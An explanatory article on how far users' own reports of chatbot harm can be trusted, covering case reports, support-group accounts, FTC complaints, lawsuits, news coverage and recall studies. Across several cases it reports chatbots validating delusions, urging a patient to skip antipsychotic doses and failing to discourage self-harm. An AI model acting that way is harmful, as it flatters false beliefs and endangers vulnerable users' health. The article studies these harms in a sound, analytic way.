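# How trustworthy are users' own reports of being harmed by a chatbot?

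## What a harm report claims and how it can be checked

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT hold conversations using large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. People use them for work, company and medical questions, and some say the conversations harmed them. They describe delusions, dependence, self-harm and dangerous advice in surveys, in support groups, to doctors, to journalists and in court. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 users who had reported harm. They note that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. A month later, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards.

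A harm report is a statement that using a chatbot harmed a particular person. It is first-hand if the affected user makes it, and second-hand if a relative, partner, friend or other observer does. Lawyers, regulators and researchers often treat such reports as evidence of misbehaviour, meaning chatbot conduct that breaks a stated standard, such as the developer's published rules or accepted clinical practice. Even a short report makes several claims, and some are better evidence than others.

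### Five claims in one sentence

A user might say, "The chatbot told me to stop my medication, and I ended up in hospital." The user is making five claims, and each needs its own reference measure, an independent measure to check it against.

| Claim | In the example | Reference measure | What the user can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The person consulted the chatbot, for some amount of time | Account records; the times of messages in the chat log | A rough idea of how much and how often |
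| Content | It advised stopping the medication | The chat log, the stored text of the conversations | The words as remembered |
| Outcome | The person went into hospital | Hospital records, laboratory tests, a diagnosis | Distress, and what happened at home |
| Cause | Without the advice, there would have been no admission | The order of events, other possible causes, comparison with similar people; randomised trials for effects in general | Their reasons for acting, but not what would have happened otherwise |
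| Fault | The advice broke a standard | The log, read against the developer's rules or clinical practice | Whether it felt wrong |

In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, the psychiatrists Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a case close to the invented report. A 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A peer-support worker gained his trust and learned that he spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. Noah had repeatedly endorsed his belief that all chemicals are poisons and had encouraged him to skip doses. The psychiatrists call this a "likely contributor" to the poor response and say that other factors, such as his lack of insight into his illness, may also have contributed. They are fairly firm about his chatbot use and the outcome, but more guarded about the cause. Their evidence for what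 Noah said appears to be the patient's own account. The safety plan they drew up with him included deleting his chat history. That may well have been good treatment, but it also removed the only record anyone could have used to check Noah's advice.

Some claims in a report can be much better supported than others. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood held 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range, and bromide poisoning can produce paranoia and hallucinations. The harm is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. As he recovered, the man said he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after reading on ChatGPT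 that bromide can take the place of chloride. The doctors suspect that the reply concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning, but they had no chat log and concede that nobody will ever know for certain what the reply was. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a press account of the same case, makes the firmer claim that the chatbot suggested the swap, with no new evidence for it.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages, the earliest from three months before she reached hospital. The log supports the claims about use and content. The chatbot had falsely told her that a boy returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Hospital staff documented her illness, but its cause remains an open question.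 She had a family history of mood disorder, and around the time she fell ill she was also coping with school pressure and romantic rejection, drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and probably fighting a virus. Her doctors eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder.

### What only the user can know

A first-hand report is sometimes better evidence than a log, which holds only text and times. A log cannot establish whether the user swallowed the tablets, slept, went to work or told a friend. Eichenberger and colleagues learned why a man was eating sodium bromide only because he told them, and no blood test could have shown the reason. A log also cannot establish what the conversations meant to the user. The girl in Aquilina's case later recalled sitting up at night for five hours with the chatbot and said "it was like a replacement friend".

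Distress is the clearest example, since the person who feels it is the main witness to it. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people with experience of mental health problems who had had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot, and analysed 290 such episodes. In 51% of them the effects had interfered with daily activities, and in 7.6% they had lasted up to a year or more. A researcher could not have learned either figure from the conversations alone. The survey asked separately about the chatbot's behaviour, its impact and the surrounding circumstances, which are roughly the distinctions a careful reader needs. But it defined psychological harm as a negative impact on well-being "caused by" the chatbot's actions, so respondents who reported such harm were vouching for both an outcome and its cause, though they know far more about the outcome.

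Users can also be poorly informed about the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, acknowledges that users may be unaware of developer instructions in the conversation that they cannot see. It adds that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to process, and that the user may not realise this. Somebody who mentioned a diagnosis early in a very long conversation may sincerely report that the chatbot "knew" about it when the model was no longer receiving that message.

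*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients tell their clinician they use a chatbot but withhold what they typed into it. The clinician can then confirm that the patient uses a chatbot, but has nothing to check claims about the content of the conversations against.

### Harm and misbehaviour are separate questions

Even a report that is right about use, content, outcome and cause does not establish fault. For decades, medicine has distinguished causing harm from being at fault. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, describes a patient who had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The examination was justified and the doctors performed it properly, but it probably caused the stroke, so reviewers counted an injury from medical care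 without negligence. The primer also describes a nurse who hands one patient's pills to another patient, who notices and does not take them. Safety specialists call this kind of error, which causes no injury, a near miss. Similar situations occur with chatbots.

| | Use harmed the user | Use harmed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Misbehaviour** | A chatbot encourages a patient to skip antipsychotic doses. He skips them and relapses. | A user asks whether to leave her boyfriend. The chatbot replies that the relationship is over. She laughs and closes the window. |
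| **Acceptable conduct** | A chatbot lists a drug's side effects accurately and urges the user to talk to the prescriber. The list frightens him, he stops the drug and he relapses. | A chatbot explains correctly when to take a tablet. The user takes it and stays well. |

The man frightened by an accurate list would be making a true harm report, but a regulator would be wrong to count it as misbehaviour. The woman with the boyfriend has no harm to report, yet OpenAI's rules classify an answer very like the one she received as a violation because the chatbot should not make such a decision for the user. Harm reports will therefore overstate misbehaviour in some cases and miss it in others, even if everyone who makes one is perfectly accurate.

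The same gap affects official counting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) aims to count the conversations per year in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users seeking support. The matching incidents were mostly accounts of actual self-harm and the lawsuits that followed, along with composite stories about chatbots' general tendencies. Removing the composites and duplicates left one case from 2024 and three from 2025. Because these four cases are known tragedies, they don't indicate how often a chatbot gave a dangerous reply to someone who was not hurt.

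Judging whether a chatbot was at fault requires a standard, and the standard for chatbots is new and still changing. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and it admits that its models do not yet fully meet that target. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company rewrote its rules to make explicit that a model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. That rule is directly relevant when a chatbot agrees that all chemicals are poisons. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision, on August 18, 2026, to the handling of false premises. A fair reviewer therefore has to check which version applied on the day of the conversation. The reviewer also needs to see the instructions in force, since users and developers may override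 many of the defaults, and a reply that would otherwise be a violation may be permissible as role-play.

Auditors can test whether chatbots follow such rules without any harm report. *SpecEval* (2025) covered 16 models from six developers. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% adherence to its developer's published principles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some rules, including the one on regulated advice. These models are older, and scores on test prompts don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Still, the audit makes it hard to dismiss a user's claim of fault by arguing that chatbots reliably follow their own rules.

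### Terms for error

A report is reliable if it is consistent, such as when the same person gives the same account a month later, or when two readers classify it the same way. It is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A report can be reliable without being valid, because a user can tell the same mistaken story for years.

Reference measures can be unreliable too. According to PSNet, two experienced clinicians who independently review a patient's chart usually agree only moderately on whether medical care caused an injury. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two people judging whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule will also disagree sometimes, so a mismatch between a report and a reviewer's verdict is not always the reporter's error.

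A false positive is a report of chatbot harm that did not happen. The user may be sincere, having fallen ill for an unrelated reason and mistakenly blamed the chatbot. A false negative is chatbot harm that goes unreported. When the man with bromide poisoning arrived, he blamed his neighbour and told staff that he took no medicines or supplements, so a survey that morning would have recorded no chatbot harm.

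Positive predictive value is the share of positive reports that are true, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* describes a blood test given to 1,000 people, of whom 384 have a disease. Of the 427 people who test positive, 369 have the disease, a positive predictive value of 86%. If the same test were given to a population in which only 1 person in 100 has the disease, the value would drop to about 9%, because healthy people with false positives would outnumber the few sick people. Similarly, a question about chatbot harm that works well in a clinic for affected users could be badly misleading in a survey of the general public.

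### From a report to a probability

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how far one report should move a reader's opinion. It is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the report carries no information. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, give the rule for using it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

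Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. "Prior" means before the report and "posterior" means after it. In Deeks and Altman's medical example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of obstructive airway disease, then learns that the patient has smoked very heavily. Such a history is about 20 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, so the probability rises to 69%.

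Suppose instead that there is a prior probability of 1 in 100 that a chatbot's advice led to a particular patient's relapse. Suppose also that the patient is 20 times more likely to report this if it is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are then 1/99 × 20, or 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

The result is easier to understand as a count of people. Among 10,000 patients, the claim is true of 100 and false of 9,900. If 20% of the first group make the report, there are 20 true reports. If 1% of the second group make it, there are 99 false ones, so 20 of the 119 reports are true.

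Both inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. With a prior of 1 in 10, the same report would bring the probability to 69%, as in the smoking example. With a prior of 1 in 100 and a ratio of 5, it would reach only about 5%. Each of the five claims also has its own prior and ratio. A patient's report that they were in hospital deserves far more confidence than their explanation of why. If each claim is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

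Further evidence multiplies the odds again. A second item with a ratio of 20 would raise the 17% to about 80% if it is independent of the first. A pharmacy record of uncollected prescriptions might qualify. A mother's report of what her son told her adds much less, because it would repeat any mistake he made.

### Weak proof, good reason to look

A 17% probability that a chatbot caused a relapse is too low to conclude that it did, but it is 17 times the starting figure. Whether to investigate also depends on how much work the check takes and how much harm could follow from ignoring a true report. Reading a log with the user's consent may take an afternoon. If the report is true and the chatbot gives similar advice to other patients, ignoring it could damage the health of many of them. The check is therefore justified even at a probability well below one half.

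Drug regulators already work this way. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a quarterly list of possible safety problems that its staff have found wholly or partly through reports of side effects. In *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency stresses that listing a drug means only that it is evaluating the possible problem, not that the drug causes it. Some evaluations lead to no action, and others lead to a new warning label or the drug's withdrawal.

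The doctors in the bromide case did the same thing on a small scale. They couldn't recover their patient's conversation, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors presume a medical professional would have asked. Because replies vary with the messages before them, this test cannot establish what the patient read, but it is direct evidence of the chatbot's behavior that does not depend on his memory.

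## Who reports harm and who does not

People choose whether to report that a chatbot harmed them, and those who do may differ a lot from those who don't. The resulting distortion, called self-selection, can mislead readers even when every report is accurate. Suppose chatbots harm 100 people, ten of whom end up in hospital. If five of those ten report the harm but only three of the other 90 do, five of the eight reports will involve a hospital stay. A reader might conclude that most chatbot harm leads to a hospital stay, when the real share is 10%.

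### What each channel attracts

Much of the research on chatbot harm draws on one support group, the Human Line Project. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how it began. A relative of Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to fill in an online form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and heard back from about ten, and six of those replies involved a death or a hospital stay. He had contacted people who had already posted about something alarming, so the six-in-ten rate does not apply to chatbot users in general.

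The group offers understanding to people who have been through a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build a false belief together. It now has around 200 members, including some of these people's friends and relatives. A user who laughed off one strange conversation has little reason to join. The group may also be awkward for someone who still loves their chatbot. One moderator says that members who have recently left a spiral can deeply upset the relatives when they still speak of their bot with reverence.

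Complaints to a regulator come from a different mix of people. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on a year of complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, obtained through a public-records request. There were 93, some of them about everyday problems such as cancelling a subscription. Gizmodo printed eight, most of which describe psychological harm. Filing a complaint takes little effort, but it mainly appeals to people who want a company or a government to do something. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication during a delusional breakdown, and that she couldn't find a phone number for the company. A user in Virginia, who had come to fear assassination, asked for an investigation and financial compensation. Another, in Florida, had already written a legal demand letter. A request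 for compensation doesn't make a complaint false, since people who have truly been harmed want compensation too, but it does give the writer a reason to stress fault and damages.

Several of these complaints also rely on what the chatbot said about itself. A user in Pennsylvania says ChatGPT admitted that it misled them because it was programmed to put the brand before customers' well-being. Language models can produce a plausible account of their own motives whether or not it is true, so this is very weak evidence about how OpenAI built the system. A complaint from Washington state ends with a line presenting it as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote at least part of it. If so, the user's explanation of the harm may have come from the chatbot accused of causing it. The FTC had removed identifying details, and Gizmodo could not verify any of the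 complaints.

Suing is harder than reporting harm in other ways, because a plaintiff needs a defendant, an injury serious enough to justify the cost, and a law that the defendant may have broken. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. In a support group he might have talked mostly about trust or loneliness, but his suit has to focus on how the law was broken. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Settlements that large give lawyers good reason to look for more cases and to pick the gravest. But plaintiffs must expect the company's lawyers to read their private conversations, which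 probably deters some people with strong claims.

Researchers and campaigners also collect reports themselves. SPIRALS, a Stanford research group, recruits with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, invites people to describe harm from AI on a form called the *AI Harms Register* (2026). These are sensible ways to find cases, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because users who came to no harm aren't invited to respond.

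### What reaches the news

News coverage selects again from what the other channels supply. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 English and French articles that appeared between September 2025 and January 2026 and described 36 separate cases. They could code an outcome for 61 of the articles:

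| Outcome | Articles |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 35 |
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12 |
| Other harm | 7 |
| Death from another cause | 3 |
| Suicide attempt | 2 |
| Self-harm | 1 |
| Hospital stay followed by suicide | 1 |

The review's abstract refers to these 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases, so the figures must count articles. A suicide that five newspapers covered counts five times. The 57% therefore measures how much press attention suicide received, not what share of the 36 people died that way.

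Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 involved a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Newspapers are far more likely to cover a child's death than a child's temporary distress, and that alone would produce these figures, though chatbots may also be more dangerous to children.

Chung and colleagues also recorded each article's main evidence. This was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61, family testimony in eight and a lawsuit or complaint in seven. Only one relied on a police or medical document. The articles therefore have better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than of the user's health. The weak health evidence matters more for a claim that somebody became psychotic than for a death, which is rarely in dispute. It also makes other causes hard to assess, and only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation.

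News reports and lawsuits cover many of the same cases. Of the 71 articles, 45 had an entry for legal action, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. The other 26 articles had no entry, so the share of all 71 that mentioned a lawsuit could be anywhere from 59% to 96%. Even at the low end, which cases journalists cover depends a great deal on which families have found a lawyer.

### The 185 accounts from the Human Line Project

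The largest set of these accounts comes from the support group's form. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses the group gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. They removed responses that were empty, duplicated or too thin, which cut the first-hand accounts by 31%, from 137 to 95, but the second-hand accounts by only 10%, from 100 to 90. Parents, siblings, children and partners wrote most of the second-hand accounts.

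Two raters with clinical experience coded each account for particular symptoms, chatbot behaviours and consequences, and a third settled disagreements. The raters judged delusions to be present in 102 accounts (55.1%). Of those, 50 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Isolation appeared in 56.8% of all accounts, relationship breakdown in 33.0%, a hospital admission in 21.1% and job loss in 16.8%. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

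A different pair of clinicians could easily have arrived at a figure for delusions several points away from 55%. Before the third rater stepped in, the first two agreed on 70.8% of accounts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts written after the event often don't show how firmly someone held a belief or whether they tested it.

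The paper presents its findings as an early warning and draws no conclusion about prevalence or cause. It discloses that one author, Brisson, runs the Human Line Project and that two others have received OpenAI funding for separate research. The King's College London team did the coding independently of the Human Line Project.

### Why relatives' accounts differ from users' own

Isolation appeared in second-hand accounts 53.9 percentage points more often than in first-hand ones, and loss of insight (failure to recognise that one's beliefs or behaviour are a sign of illness) appeared 37.9 points more often. Morrin and colleagues suggest that affected people may lack the insight to report what happened to them, and that relatives may be reporting worse cases. Users and relatives also filled in different forms, which could explain the differences too. The table sets some of the results beside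 what the second-hand form asked.

| Feature | Question on the second-hand form | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Direct question, plus a box on a checklist of harms | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | Direct question | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Delusions | Box on the checklist | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Hospital admission | Box on the checklist | 20.0% | 22.2% |
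| Loss of insight | None | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | None | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | None | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Some users may not report harm because they don't realise they have been harmed. Someone convinced that ChatGPT is alive sees nothing to complain about. Michigan Public describes a man called James who spent $900 on a computer to free the chatbot from OpenAI. He was still planning the rescue when he read a *New York Times* article about another user and realised that the same thing had happened to him. Before then, he would have had no reason to fill in a harm form, though his friends might have had reason to.

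The accounts fit this explanation fairly well. Eight first-hand accounts described recovery and six described ongoing symptoms, while no second-hand accounts described recovery and 24 described ongoing symptoms. Users seem to write after an episode, while relatives often write during one. Lack of insight should also matter less for events that are hard to miss, and users and relatives did mention hospital admission about equally often. The gap in insight could be even wider than it looks, because the raters had only the written accounts, and a user who still lacks insight is unlikely to mention it.

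The evidence that relatives report worse cases is weaker. Hospital admissions were not clearly more common in their accounts than in users' own, and involuntary admissions were nearly equal, at 8.4% and 8.9%. But the groups are small, and a real difference of ten percentage points in admissions would be easy to miss. Relatives also reported some grave outcomes that users did not, such as divorce, or could not, such as death. Eleven second-hand accounts and no first-hand ones mentioned divorce, which is unsurprising because 30 of the writers were partners or former partners. They may have come forward because the harm affected them too, and a couple can split up after a fairly mild illness as well as a severe one.

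Differences between the forms can produce very large gaps on their own. The second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses, which appeared in 54.7% of first-hand accounts but only 8.9% of second-hand ones. That 45.8-point gap doesn't show that the relatives were describing people with healthier pasts. For isolation, the second-hand form had both a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and a box to tick, which probably explains much of the 53.9-point gap in the other direction.

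The forms explain the 37.9-point gap in loss of insight less well, since relatives had no question about it. They did have to say whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, and a rater could infer lost insight from the answer, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. Relatives hardly ever mentioned a chatbot encouraging harm, partly because they weren't asked about it, but also because most of them had probably not seen the conversations. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking both groups the same questions and collecting pairs of accounts about the same person.

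### Several studies of the same people

The number of publications on chatbot harm can exaggerate how many people they describe. Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 users, whom they found through the Human Line Project and through journalists. Some had already appeared in prominent news stories. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modelled how users and chatbots influence each other, using logs from 19 people recruited through the same support group and media contacts. One paper counts 391,562 messages and the other 390,447, so these are almost certainly the same 19 people. Moore and colleagues mention another study that interviewed many of them. Some may also appear in the 185 accounts, but the overlap is hard to measure because the Human Line Project removed names before sharing those accounts.

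Allan Brooks, for example, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics. He told his story to *The New York Times*, helped to found the support group, became one of its moderators and sued OpenAI. He is the user James read about. Moore and colleagues thank him, along with Brisson and the group, for connecting them with participants. Someone who collected a news article, a lawsuit, a support-group testimony and an academic paper might count four separate sources, even though Brooks had a part in all of them.

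News outlets also repeat cases. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that a chatbot promised the writer Micky Small a meeting with a soulmate from past lives. Four months later, CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opened with Small waiting for the same meeting. Her account may well be true, but both articles describe a single case.

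Incident databases can repeat existing evidence. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles into AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, records news coverage of the 19-user log study as an incident. Another, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, does the same for a study of Danish patient records. The Danish researchers did not rely on volunteers from a support group, so their study is a separate source of evidence, but the database entry about it adds no further evidence.

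Repetition therefore adds much less evidence than it seems to, because a second account multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the first. Studying the same people again can still help check what they said. Moore and colleagues report that journalists had confirmed real-life events described in some of the logs, and that the interviews also matched the logs. This makes those accounts more believable, but it doesn't add to the number of people affected. All 19 users showed delusional thinking, but the researchers left out logs without signs of it, so this result doesn't show how common delusions are among people who report harm.

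### What drug safety can teach

Drug regulators use the term "spontaneous report" for a side-effect report that a doctor or patient sends in unprompted. Such reports are good at revealing harms that nobody had thought to look for. They work best when the harm is otherwise very rare, as with bromide poisoning after reading a chatbot's reply, because a few cases then stand out. Psychosis and suicide are much harder to attribute to chatbots from such reports, since some of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots would become psychotic or take their own lives in any year even without them.

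Spontaneous reports can't supply a rate, because their number depends on three things at once:

true reports = users × share harmed × share of the harmed who report

A chatbot with 10 million users that harmed 1 in 10,000 of them would harm 1,000 people. If 2% of those people reported it, there would be 20 reports. If a big newspaper story then raised that share to 10%, there would be 100, even though the chatbot was no more dangerous than before. The count would also grow fivefold if the chatbot had five times as many users or became five times as harmful, and no one could tell from the reports alone which of these had happened.

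When publicity prompts people to report harm, drug-safety specialists call it stimulated reporting. James contacted the support group because of a newspaper article, and Moore and colleagues publicised their survey partly through a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions. James's report was real and would have been missing without the article. But the same article could also have led someone who had fallen ill for unrelated reasons to blame a chatbot, and a rise in the count would include both kinds of report.

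*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* suggests that incident counts can rise sharply even as chatbots respond badly in a smaller share of conversations. In the OECD monitor, matching entries about chatbots and self-harm rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, before duplicates and general stories were removed. Using usage data and OpenAI's published figures, the paper estimates that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot, and the paper gives only a 59% probability that use was growing while each conversation became less risky.

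### The case that most harm goes unreported

Self-selection can be a reason to distrust large counts, but it may also mean that the reports capture only a small part of the harm. Before an event appears in a public database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell somebody. The story then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only 1 in 64 would appear in the database. The real proportions are unknown, and some steps are surely harder than others.

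Harm can go unreported for many reasons. Brooks speaks of shame and embarrassment, and James would give only his middle name because he feared trouble at work. The mother in Utah couldn't find anyone at the company to call. Some people are too ill to recognise what is happening, and some have died. Others blame something else, as the man with bromide poisoning blamed his neighbour. Slow or minor harm is especially easy to miss. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends may never think of it as an incident, and newspapers are unlikely to cover it. People who don't speak English, or who live far from journalists and lawyers, are also less likely to appear in reports.

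Known reports could cover only a small share of the people harmed. OpenAI estimates that about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs that could point to mania or psychosis. That would be some 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, as Michigan Public points out. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. But if it harmed just 1 in 3,000 of them, that would be about as many people as there are accounts in the analysis by Morrin and colleagues, which covered 185. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports only about 200 complaints against major AI companies in the FTC's database, on every subject from poor service to sexual content.

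Chatbot misbehaviour also seems to be underreported. Hardly any of the estimated 4 million bad responses in 2025 led to a public report, though most of them may have harmed nobody.

There would also be few reports if harm were rare, so the argument for under-reporting needs an outside estimate of how many people are at risk. OpenAI's figures provide a rough one, and they make it likely that unreported cases far outnumber false reports. That doesn't make any particular complaint more believable, since a support group could miss most of the people whom chatbots harm and still include members whose illness had another cause. For harms this private, the framework recommends surveys of the general population and data from the companies.

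## What users remember about their chatbot use

A survey of the general population can reach people who would never complain to anyone, but it depends on their memory, and they may have a lot to remember. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users, who exported their chat logs and donated them to the researchers. The average donor had been active for nearly two years and had held about 460 conversations, totaling some 2,750 exchanges.

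Suppose a user says, "I was on it about an hour a day, mostly for recipes, and it told me to stop taking my tablets." She is estimating how much she used the chatbot, summarising what she used it for and recalling what it said. She could be badly wrong about how much she used it and still correctly remember that it told her to stop taking her tablets.

### How much people used it

Few people keep a running total of their screen time, so when asked, they estimate it from what seems typical. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, explain that frequent habits that are part of daily life are especially hard to recall because the separate occasions blur together. They pooled studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use with logs. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1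 a perfect one. At that level, logged use accounts for only about 14% of the variation in reported use.

Parry and colleagues also compared a group's average self-report with its average logged use in 49 cases. Only three of the reported averages were within 5% of the logged figure. Another 23 were too high and 23 were too low, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Individuals' reports were probably often less accurate than these averages, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in an average.

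These studies predate ChatGPT, and most were about phones. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) applied a looser test to TikTok users and found their estimates more accurate. About 60% chose a range of hours that matched their log to within 25%, and nearly all the others overestimated. When estimating how often they used the app, 74% were about right, and two-thirds of the others guessed too low. The direction of a survey's error would therefore have depended on whether it asked about hours or visits.

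There is some evidence that people underestimate the time they spend with chatbots. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group to predict how long simple tasks, such as naming five Olympic medallists, would take with a chatbot's help, then timed other people doing them. The predictions averaged 43 seconds, but the tasks took an average of 86. Predictions for working without a chatbot were about right. People also expected to choose the chatbot for 33% of tasks, while those given the choice used it for 47%. The study didn't measure memory directly, but people who can't recall how much they used a chatbot last month have to estimate it from a general idea of their habits, and the predictions in this study were too low.

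Rare uses are easy to miss altogether. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked workers on Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. About 11% said yes. The researchers also matched ChatGPT logs donated by 408 other workers to the studies those workers had completed, and found that 68% had used it for at least one. All the donors used ChatGPT every week, compared with 63% of the people surveyed, but that can't explain the whole gap. If 68% of the weekly users in the survey had used AI to help complete a study and nobody else had, the overall figure would still be 43%.

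Some workers may have lied to protect their accounts. To allow for this, Sehgal and colleagues gave another group short lists of statements and asked only how many were true. Some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference in average counts gives an estimate of how many people it applies to without identifying them. That method gave 14%, which is not clearly higher than 11%. Forgetting may be part of the explanation, because the donors had completed about 1,700 studies each and used ChatGPT in only 1% of them. Others may not have thought that one quick question counted as help. Dangerous advice is more memorable than a survey question, but a user who received it once among thousands of ordinary answers could still fail to mention it.

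### What people used it for

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people know what they use chatbots for. It examines how often users hand a chatbot a judgement or decision on a personal matter, and whether they realise they are doing it. It distinguishes eight roles that a chatbot can play, which the survey described roughly as follows.

| Task | User hands over the judgement | User keeps the judgement |
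|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Explain why someone thinks or acts in a certain way | Suggest several possible explanations |
| Judging | Judge whether something is right or wrong | Help me get more information to make a judgement |
| Choosing | Decide what I should do | Help me think through my options |
| Writing to people | Decide what to say, or write it for me | Improve what I wrote |

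The 52 participants first marked the roles they had used in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. They then uploaded their histories, which contained 140,834 messages, and saw an analysis of them. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned about 22% of the messages to one of the eight roles and the rest to none.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Picking at random from the eight roles would have given six or seven correct answers. Participants underrated roles that handed over a judgement more often than other roles. When such a role was among a participant's three most common, the participant ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. The percentages were the same when Cheng and colleagues counted only messages from the past six months, so the gap didn't arise because the logs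 covered a longer period than the question did.

Labelling errors could account for some of this. Two experts labelled a sample of 219 messages, and their agreement with Gemini (Cohen's kappa of 0.67 and 0.71) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.67). Random labelling errors would distort the rankings and make some participants who remembered correctly appear to be wrong, so 12 out of 52 probably understates how well people know their main use.

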